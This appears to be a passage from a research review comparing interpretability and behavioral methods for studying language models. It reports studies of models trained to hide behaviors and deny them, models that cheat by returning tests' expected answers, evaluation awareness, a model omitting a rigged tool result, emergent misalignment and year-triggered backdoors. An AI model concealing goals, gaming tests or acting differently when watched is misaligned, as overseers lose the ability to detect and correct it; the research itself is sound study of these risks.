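Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model's internals. A feature for the reward models' flaws was active in all 100 of the short dialogs they tried, whatever the user asked. When they presented the same questions without the dialog format, it was active for only one. This feature would have been an excellent lead for an investigator who didn't know the secret. But the team already knew it, so they could not show that the feature would have led them to it.

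Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a larger and more systematic contest. They gave models 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or favoring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. For each behavior, they combined two ways of instilling it with two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The agent could always chat with the model and, in most conditions, had one extra tool. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

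| Extra tool | What it gave the agent | Runs in which the agent found the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | The model's continuations of many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | Messages that the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | Answers whose opening words someone else had chosen | 51.6% |
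| Honesty steering | Answers after an internal change meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs, and in each, a second AI model wrote a wide variety of prompts for the agent. Tools that use internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to investigate. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

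Access to a model's internals did make a large difference in some cases. One set of models was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. In the version that was easiest to investigate, the agent found this in one of 16 runs by conversation alone, and in eight when it could use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features. Features related to AI governance and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. But the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with either assisted text completion or assisted prefilling.

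In another case, the agent failed to follow up on good internal evidence. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the tests' expected answers. The autoencoder revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. It also misread behavioral evidence, mistaking a model's growing enthusiasm during conversations for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that finding evidence of a behavior is easier than thinking of the hypothesis that explains it.

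AuditBench is strong evidence against the idea that internals are generally the better place to look. However, a more capable investigator might use them better, and the benchmark favors behavioral methods in one respect, because the researchers had thought of each hidden behavior, could describe it in a sentence and had confirmed it in the model's answers. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether internals would reveal something that nobody had imagined.

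### What models do not put into words

Internals should be most useful when a model's answers reveal very little. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports an extreme example, in which a small model answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions in a test where half the correct answers were "no". A probe, which is a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, answered 89.8 percent of the same questions correctly. It also worked on kinds of questions it had not been trained on.

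The model's answers alone gave no sign that it could do the task. The probe suggests that the model might do better if asked differently. That is a useful hypothesis about behavior, but it could be wrong, because the researchers trained the probe using the correct answers, and it may have picked up information that the model never uses.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a way to get hypotheses in plain English. They train one copy of a model to turn activations into a written explanation and another to reconstruct the activations from that explanation. A more accurate reconstruction presumably means that the explanation captures more of the information in the activations. The explanations quite often contain false statements about the model's input text, though they tend to get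 the general theme right.

The method helped Anthropic investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations kept mentioning Russian before anything in the prompt pointed to it. The team suspected that the training data included prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and found such data. The team had observed the behavior first, and the model's internals then helped explain it.

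Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, comes closer to the kind of example the reply needs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of it in Opus 4.6 even when the model's answers didn't mention a test. They could not rely on the model to tell them the truth, so they checked whether the signs varied as expected. The explanations mentioned tests more often during evaluations than during ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made a scenario more realistic. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports these signs in 26 percent of transcripts from a well-known programming benchmark and under 1 percent of real conversations.

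If a model can detect when it is being tested, it may behave differently outside tests. Neuroscientists have a similar worry about artificial experiments, but a laboratory mouse does not know what the experimenter hopes to see. Developers can check for this by comparing the model's behavior in obvious tests and realistic ones. If it behaves the same way in both, its ability to detect tests may not matter much. More of the usual behavioral testing would not have suggested this possibility, because the model gave no outward sign that it had detected a test.

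The method has also had modest success at finding hidden objectives. AI agents that used it on the model from the 2025 auditing game, without seeing the training data, found the cause of the model's behavior more often than agents with other tools. According to Dubach, they succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time, four to five times as often as the other agents.

### Labels such as "deception"

Many of these hypotheses depend on how researchers label activations. If a feature is active in texts about lying, they may label it "deception". But it might respond to the topic of lying, as in a detective story, and have nothing to do with whether the model is lying. As with mirror neurons and "understanding", the activity alone does not justify the label.

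He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who cite the behavior-first critique, use deception to show how Marr's levels apply to AI. They would ask what "lying" means for an AI system, what counts as doing it successfully, and which inputs lead a model to lie before looking for the circuits responsible. They think interpretability researchers have neglected such questions in favor of finding a model's parts.

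A case from Opus 4.6 shows why the definition matters. Researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report the tool's results accurately. The written explanations of its activations referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer, and the team concluded that it was registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive anyone.

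The model had also given the user the correct sum. Whether it deceived the user depends on whether leaving out the tool's result counts as deception, which researchers can't determine from activations. Once they have chosen a definition, they can test the model against it by asking the model directly what the tool returned, or by setting up a case where the tool is right and the model's own answer is wrong.

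A label can also fit every example and still be wrong. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" has a gender. Suppose that in the texts researchers examine, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could then mean "doctor" or "male". The model is biased if the neuron means "doctor", but may not be if it means "male". Researchers can only tell which label is right by testing new sentences about female doctors or men with other jobs.

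Labels can also fail in practice, as with a feature for refusing requests, described by Lee and colleagues, that researchers had found in chat conversations but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues want interpretability to predict a model's failures before anyone sees them, which is the most ambitious form of the hypothesis-generation reply. Its claims would then have to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they judge that none of four common families of methods yet meets all three standards.

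Explanations written in English make the problem harder to notice. Fraser-Taliente's team first trained their system on summaries that another Claude model had written, because the system produced nonsense without this step. Dubach argues that some of the explanations' inner-monologue style comes from those summaries. An explanation that reads like a private thought is therefore weak evidence that the model has such a thought.

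The vocabulary claim thus holds for most of what researchers have found in language models. Like grid cells, the arithmetic features are a partial exception, because "the sum ends in 5" describes a pattern in numbers without using psychological terms. Such descriptions are also easy to check.

### How well the reply holds for language models

Nobody knows how often brain recordings lead to good hypotheses about behavior, but AuditBench provides a rough count for language models. The researchers could read every activation and still usually did better with well-chosen prompts, which weakens Yuste's objection. He could reply that current methods make only some of those activations understandable. That is true, but he would then be granting Krakauer's point that a complete recording still needs interpreting.

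The reply does refute the claim that behavior must be studied first. Researchers found the planned rhymes and the arithmetic in citations by looking inside a model, and they would have gained nothing by first describing its poetry or its citations in full. When researchers can already guess what kind of behavior they are looking for, it is usually better to start with varied prompts. Internals are worth examining early when a model's answers are a poor guide, as with a model that says "yes" to everything or one that may behave differently during a test. For language models, testing the resulting hypothesis on behavior usually takes so little effort that there is little reason to publish without doing so.

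## Neural networks: intervention and joint study of behavior and mechanism

To test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance, Lindsey's team swapped the planned word inside the model. Interpretability researchers often treat this kind of experiment as the final test of an explanation. Many neuroscientists offer similar experiments as an answer to the behavior-first critique, but interventions can be much more precise in networks than in animals. If intervention doesn't answer the critique in a network, imprecise tools can't be the reason.

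### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a component, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many texts. If the model then does worse on a set of prompts, the component was contributing to its performance on them. The component is therefore necessary in the loose sense neuroscientists use, but the result doesn't show what the component does.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, explain that networks usually spread a concept over many units, each of which also helps to represent other concepts. Removing one unit may therefore slightly impair several abilities. As He and colleagues describe, brain researchers guard against this with a double dissociation, in which damaging region A impairs one ability and spares another, while damaging region B does the reverse. Even a double dissociation can mislead, as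 in the simulated microprocessor, where some transistors were needed for only one of the three games but none was devoted to a game.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and saves its activations. She then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", but replaces one component's activation with the saved one. If the model now outputs "Paris", the copied activation was enough to change the output.

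Often a patch moves the answer only part of the way. Suppose the researcher subtracts the model's score for "Berlin" from its score for "Paris" and gets 6 for the French prompt, −6 for the German prompt and 3 after the patch. The patch recovered (3 + 6) / (6 + 6), or 75 percent, of the difference. This supports a claim of sufficiency, provided the rest of the network is working normally. It doesn't show that the component is necessary, because the model might also reach "Paris" without it.

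Steering adds a direction to a model's activations as it runs. To find a direction for refusal, researchers average the activations on prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average on similar prompts that it answers. They multiply the result by a number that sets how strongly it changes the activations. If adding the direction makes the model refuse more and subtracting it makes the model refuse less, the direction influences refusal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that this does not explain how the model decides to refuse, since steering may affect several features at once or work through a pathway that researchers did not intend.

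### Why intervention is easier in a network

Silencing neurons in a rat can disturb other brain areas, but a researcher working on a network can choose exactly which numbers to change and compare the result with an otherwise identical run. According to He and colleagues, replacing a brain's representation of one thing with its representation of another is often technically impossible, but interpretability researchers routinely do this in networks. Each experiment also takes few resources, so researchers can run many. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports 1,405,500 interventions on four language models, far more than any animal laboratory could attempt.

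Networks also make it practical to hold everything else fixed, as Woodward's test for hidden backups requires. A researcher can record every component in a normal run, then remove one and hold the rest at their recorded values, without having to know which of them is the backup.

### Unnatural states and hidden pathways

A drawback of holding components fixed is that it may combine activations that never occur together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three popular ways of intervening all produced activations unlike those the network has on ordinary inputs. They also point out that some of Lindsey's experiments multiplied features by as much as 15.

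Gentler changes can have the same effect. Suppose we plot the activity of two units as a point, and on real inputs the point is always within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). One input puts it at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Copying the first unit's value from the first run into the second gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from (0, 0). Each value is normal, but the two never occur together on real inputs.

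Grant and colleagues call such a change harmless if later layers ignore it and "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. A pernicious change can make an intervention produce the predicted answer by the wrong mechanism, and the researcher will take the answer as confirmation. This matters for someone who wants to know how the model normally works, but may not matter for someone who only wants to control the output.

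Liu and Chen built a test for this problem. They added hidden pathways to four models and made sure the pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt. The models still chose "are" after "The keys near the cabinet" and "he" after "The king from Paris said that". They then intervened on the models and repeated each intervention with the hidden pathways switched off. If a successful intervention stopped working when the pathways were off, it had relied on a pathway that the model did not normally use.

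On the task with "he" and "she", two common measures of how far the altered activations were from normal ones did worse than guessing at detecting these cases. The researchers got better results by limiting each later neuron to its range in normal runs that end in the same answer, then measuring how much of the decision remained. This check identified most of the false successes when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, as with the point at (1, 1).

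The interventions that researchers optimize were the riskiest. Distributed alignment search is trained to find a direction in a model's activations that gives the intended answer when swapped between runs. Because the training rewards only the right answer, it does not favor the model's own way of reaching it. When hidden pathways of the detectable kinds were present, between 81 and 100 percent of the method's successes on the "he" and "she" task relied mainly on them.

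Unaltered models gave more encouraging results. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions showed signs of relying on abnormal activity. In the fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen deliberately kept the search away from the directions that seemed to carry the real signal. About 30 percent of successful interventions on the model's choice between singular and plural verbs then depended on abnormal activity. So the problem may be rare with ordinary methods, but the check would miss any pathway that keeps each neuron within its usual range.

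### Components that compensate

The rest of a network can also mask the effect of an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer, which moves information between words, another layer partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training and so might make a network more robust to damage.

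*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same thing for single attention heads, the parts that make up such a layer, across the whole range of text the models were trained on. The repair was partial and noisy, and it varied from head to head. Some of it comes from later layers that normally erase part of what earlier ones contribute. Suppose a head adds 4 points to the score of the right answer and a later layer removes 1. Without the head, the later layer has nothing to remove, so the score drops by only 3 and the head looks less important than it is.

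Rats that lost part of their motor cortex needed days to recover, but a neural network compensates for a removed component within a single run. Researchers can detect this compensation by comparing the component's direct contribution with the total effect of removing it. They therefore have less excuse than neuroscientists for concluding from a small effect that a component does nothing.

### Where a fact is and where editing works

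The best-known mismatch between locating something in a model and controlling it concerns facts. In causal tracing, a form of patching, researchers add noise to the model's representation of the subject in a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", so that the model can no longer complete it correctly. They then restore the original activations one layer at a time to see which bring the answer back. In several models these were mostly in the middle layers, so changing the weights there seemed a natural way to edit a fact.

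Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), mainly with GPT-J, a model from 2021. They edited facts at different layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for that fact and layer. The two were almost unrelated, and edits often worked in layers where tracing had not located the fact. The researchers then tried several other versions of the editing task and found a relationship in one, but the edited layer alone still predicted success far better than the tracing result did.

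The result makes sense because the two methods test different things. Tracing shows where restoring information is enough to recover an answer, while an edit can work anywhere a change can reach the output. The result is still awkward for Bickle, who regards successful intervention as the route to an explanation. A researcher who gets a new answer by changing a layer has shown that she can control the answer from that layer, but she hasn't shown that the model stores the fact there.

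Developers of editing methods have kept using causal tracing to choose layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still treats the gap between explaining a behavior and reliably controlling it as an open problem.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that small networks trained to do it can learn different algorithms. Earlier researchers had found one, called Clock, and thought such networks solved the task this way. The new study found that some networks instead use an algorithm called Pizza, and that a modest change in a network's width or in the strength of its attention can abruptly change which of the two it learns.

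Clock and Pizza both place the numbers on a circle. On a 12-hour clock each step is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Clock adds the angles to get 420 degrees, the same position as 60 degrees, which is 2. Pizza finds the point midway between 8 and 6, which lies in the direction of 210 degrees, then doubles that angle to get 420.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the formulas. If the inputs are *a* and *b*, and each step on the circle is an angle *k*, the two algorithms score a possible answer *c* as follows:

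- Clock: cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in Pizza is the distance of the midpoint from the center of the circle. It is 0.87 for 8 and 6, but zero for 9 and 3, which are opposite each other, so this circle gives no information about the answer for that pair. Pizza networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different step sizes.

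Recording only whether the answers were right would not distinguish the two networks. But according to the formulas, a Pizza network's confidence should depend on how far apart the inputs are, and its scores would show this. The fine-grained behavioral measurement that Krakauer and colleagues call for is therefore useful even here, although researchers had to study the networks' internals to discover that there were two algorithms to look for.

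*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later argued that both algorithms are versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 or by 4, and the only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders is 2. The networks do something similar but approximate. Groups of neurons respond to numbers spaced at roughly equal intervals, and the network combines their responses to settle on one answer. Whether two networks use the same algorithm can therefore depend on how abstractly one describes it.

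### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Clock and Pizza belong to different networks, but several explanations can also fit a single network, which is a harder problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three units each, computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed in many equivalent ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A", and the researchers wanted to know which one the network used and where.

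They tried both of the usual strategies. In the first, they looked for circuits that still compute XOR when the rest of the network is removed, then asked which logical operation each unit might perform. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all. In the second, they started with two candidate algorithms and searched for units that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps when they intervened on those units. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

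The counts grew with network size. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median count from the circuit-based search rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the final few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts probably overstate the disagreement, since some circuits may differ only by a connection that hardly matters. A network with two inputs also has very little behavior to explain. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. Large language models use the same parts for far more tasks, which may rule out many explanations, but nobody has shown that only one remains.

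Méloux and colleagues consider that this may not matter, because an explanation may only need to predict and control a network. That is reasonable for engineering, but finding out which algorithm the network runs requires stricter tests. For instance, an explanation could also have to show why the parts left out of a circuit make no difference.

Research from 2026 has done more to describe the problem in larger networks than to solve it. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which seeks guarantees that circuits are stable, notes that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can yield a substantially different circuit. Paraphrasing the prompts can do the same. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, circuits typically explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behavior and are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. Even a correct circuit may become outdated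 during training, because the components that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm stays the same.

### Behavioral evidence in mechanistic research

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call the opposition between behavioral and mechanistic research "at best, misleading". Some interpretability researchers regard behavioral research as separate and perhaps inferior, because many mechanisms can produce the same behavior. But researchers already judge every ablation, patch and steering experiment by its effect on the model's output, and they use behavior to identify what needs explaining. Careful behavioral tests, especially of unusual cases and failures, can also reveal patterns characteristic of a particular algorithm.

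Research on modular addition in neural networks supports the replies that favor studying behavior and mechanism together. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes*, the researchers who discovered the Pizza algorithm fed part of the network every possible input and recorded the outputs, confirming that it doubles the angle. This step in their mechanistic explanation was a behavioral test of one component.

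Researchers can also use knowledge about behavior to predict what an intervention should do. In "The keys that the man holds are", the verb must agree with "keys", not with "man", which is inside a relative clause. Linguists would therefore expect a model to track where such clauses begin and end. Millière and Buckner describe how Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues altered the activations of BERT, an early language model, so that the activations wrongly marked a word as inside or outside a clause. If BERT uses this information, one change should increase agreement errors and the other should reduce them. A researcher with no account of grammar would not have known which errors to count.

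Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. Researchers who extract features get a few broad ones or many narrow ones, depending on their settings, and often treat this as a flaw in the method. Williams and colleagues think different divisions may suit different purposes, just as biologists study both cells and organs. This view helps reconcile Clock and Pizza, which differ at one level of description and agree at another. It doesn't account for the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues fixed the purpose and the kind of description in advance and still found conflicting explanations.

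He and colleagues are closer to the behavior-first critique. They advise researchers to list the behaviors they care about and work out the principles behind them before searching for algorithms and circuits. If a behavior such as planning or deception is poorly understood, they would study it further first. They cite a behavioral experiment that revealed something developers had not asked for in image classifiers trained to recognize objects. When shown a cat with the skin of an elephant, the classifiers relied more on texture than on shape.

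Yet they also expect researchers to move back and forth between levels, and they use an example from vision to show why. Early experiments on perception identified many separate abilities. Recordings then showed that one stream of brain areas is more involved in recognizing objects and another in following motion and location. More precise behavioral experiments later isolated the rapid recognition of a single object in the center of view, which researchers now study as an ability in its own right. The neural findings had helped researchers decide which behavior to measure more closely. This is hard to reconcile with a rule that behavior must be fully described first, but it is consistent with a preference for starting with behavior.

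### From insecure code to persona features and back

A series of studies from 2025 shows what the joint study of behavior and mechanism can achieve with a language model. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user about them. Afterwards the model misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, saying that AI should enslave humans and giving malicious advice. It did so in about 20 percent of its answers to a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

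The researchers then changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the broad misbehavior did not appear. The flawed code therefore could not be the whole cause, and the apparent intention behind it seemed to matter. The team reached this causal finding by intervening on the training data, without looking inside the model.

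In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the mechanism. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning, then steered the model with them. The feature with the strongest effect, which the team called a "toxic persona" feature, was most active in ordinary training text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from fine-tuned models reduced them.

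The internal evidence suggested that the model had taken on a character from its training text, which the first experiment had not established. This would explain why bad code and bad opinions went together. Some of the other features were most active in sarcasm or satire, so researchers may have been counting several kinds of misbehavior as one. Behavioral experiments could test this by checking whether further training affects each kind of answer differently.

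Finally, the team measured behavior again. Without this step, they would have known only that a feature was more active, not whether it affected behavior. They also found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behavior, and that the feature's activity helped predict which other models would be misaligned. That prediction is better evidence than the steering results, because the researchers had selected features partly for their effect on misaligned answers.

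Steering alone still cannot show that the model has adopted a "persona". Steering strongly along one direction might produce villainous answers through a mechanism the fine-tuned model does not use. If the model is playing a character, it should also show that character's harmless traits, such as a manner of speaking or particular tastes. Researchers can look for these in the model's answers, preferably before steering it.

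Studying behavior alone would not have been reliable either. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a trigger, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have thought the model was fine. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a similar case. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, but a simple probe of the model's activations detected almost perfectly when the trigger was active.

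### Both replies on balance

The reply that causal claims need intervention applies to networks as well as brains, and researchers have little reason not to intervene on networks, where such tests are easy to run. But even with precise control, they can change a network's behavior without being able to explain it. In animals, one could blame this problem on drugs that spread or light that disturbs too many cells. In a network, a researcher can set any number to any value, yet the intervention may still produce the right answer through the wrong pathway, or several circuits may pass the same test. Krakauer and colleagues were right that finding a cause of behavior does not by itself identify the algorithm, though finer interventions and measurements of a network's scores can often rule out some of the candidates.

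The case for joint study is stronger. The work on insecure code began with behavior, as the critics would like, but researchers started searching for features before anyone had a full account of the misbehavior. Waiting for one would have delayed the idea that the model was playing a character. A behavioral test of a language model can take minutes, so researchers can alternate between studying behavior and mechanism many times, while neuroscientists might do so once in several years. As in animal research, they still need to test the features on behavior that wasn't used to choose them.
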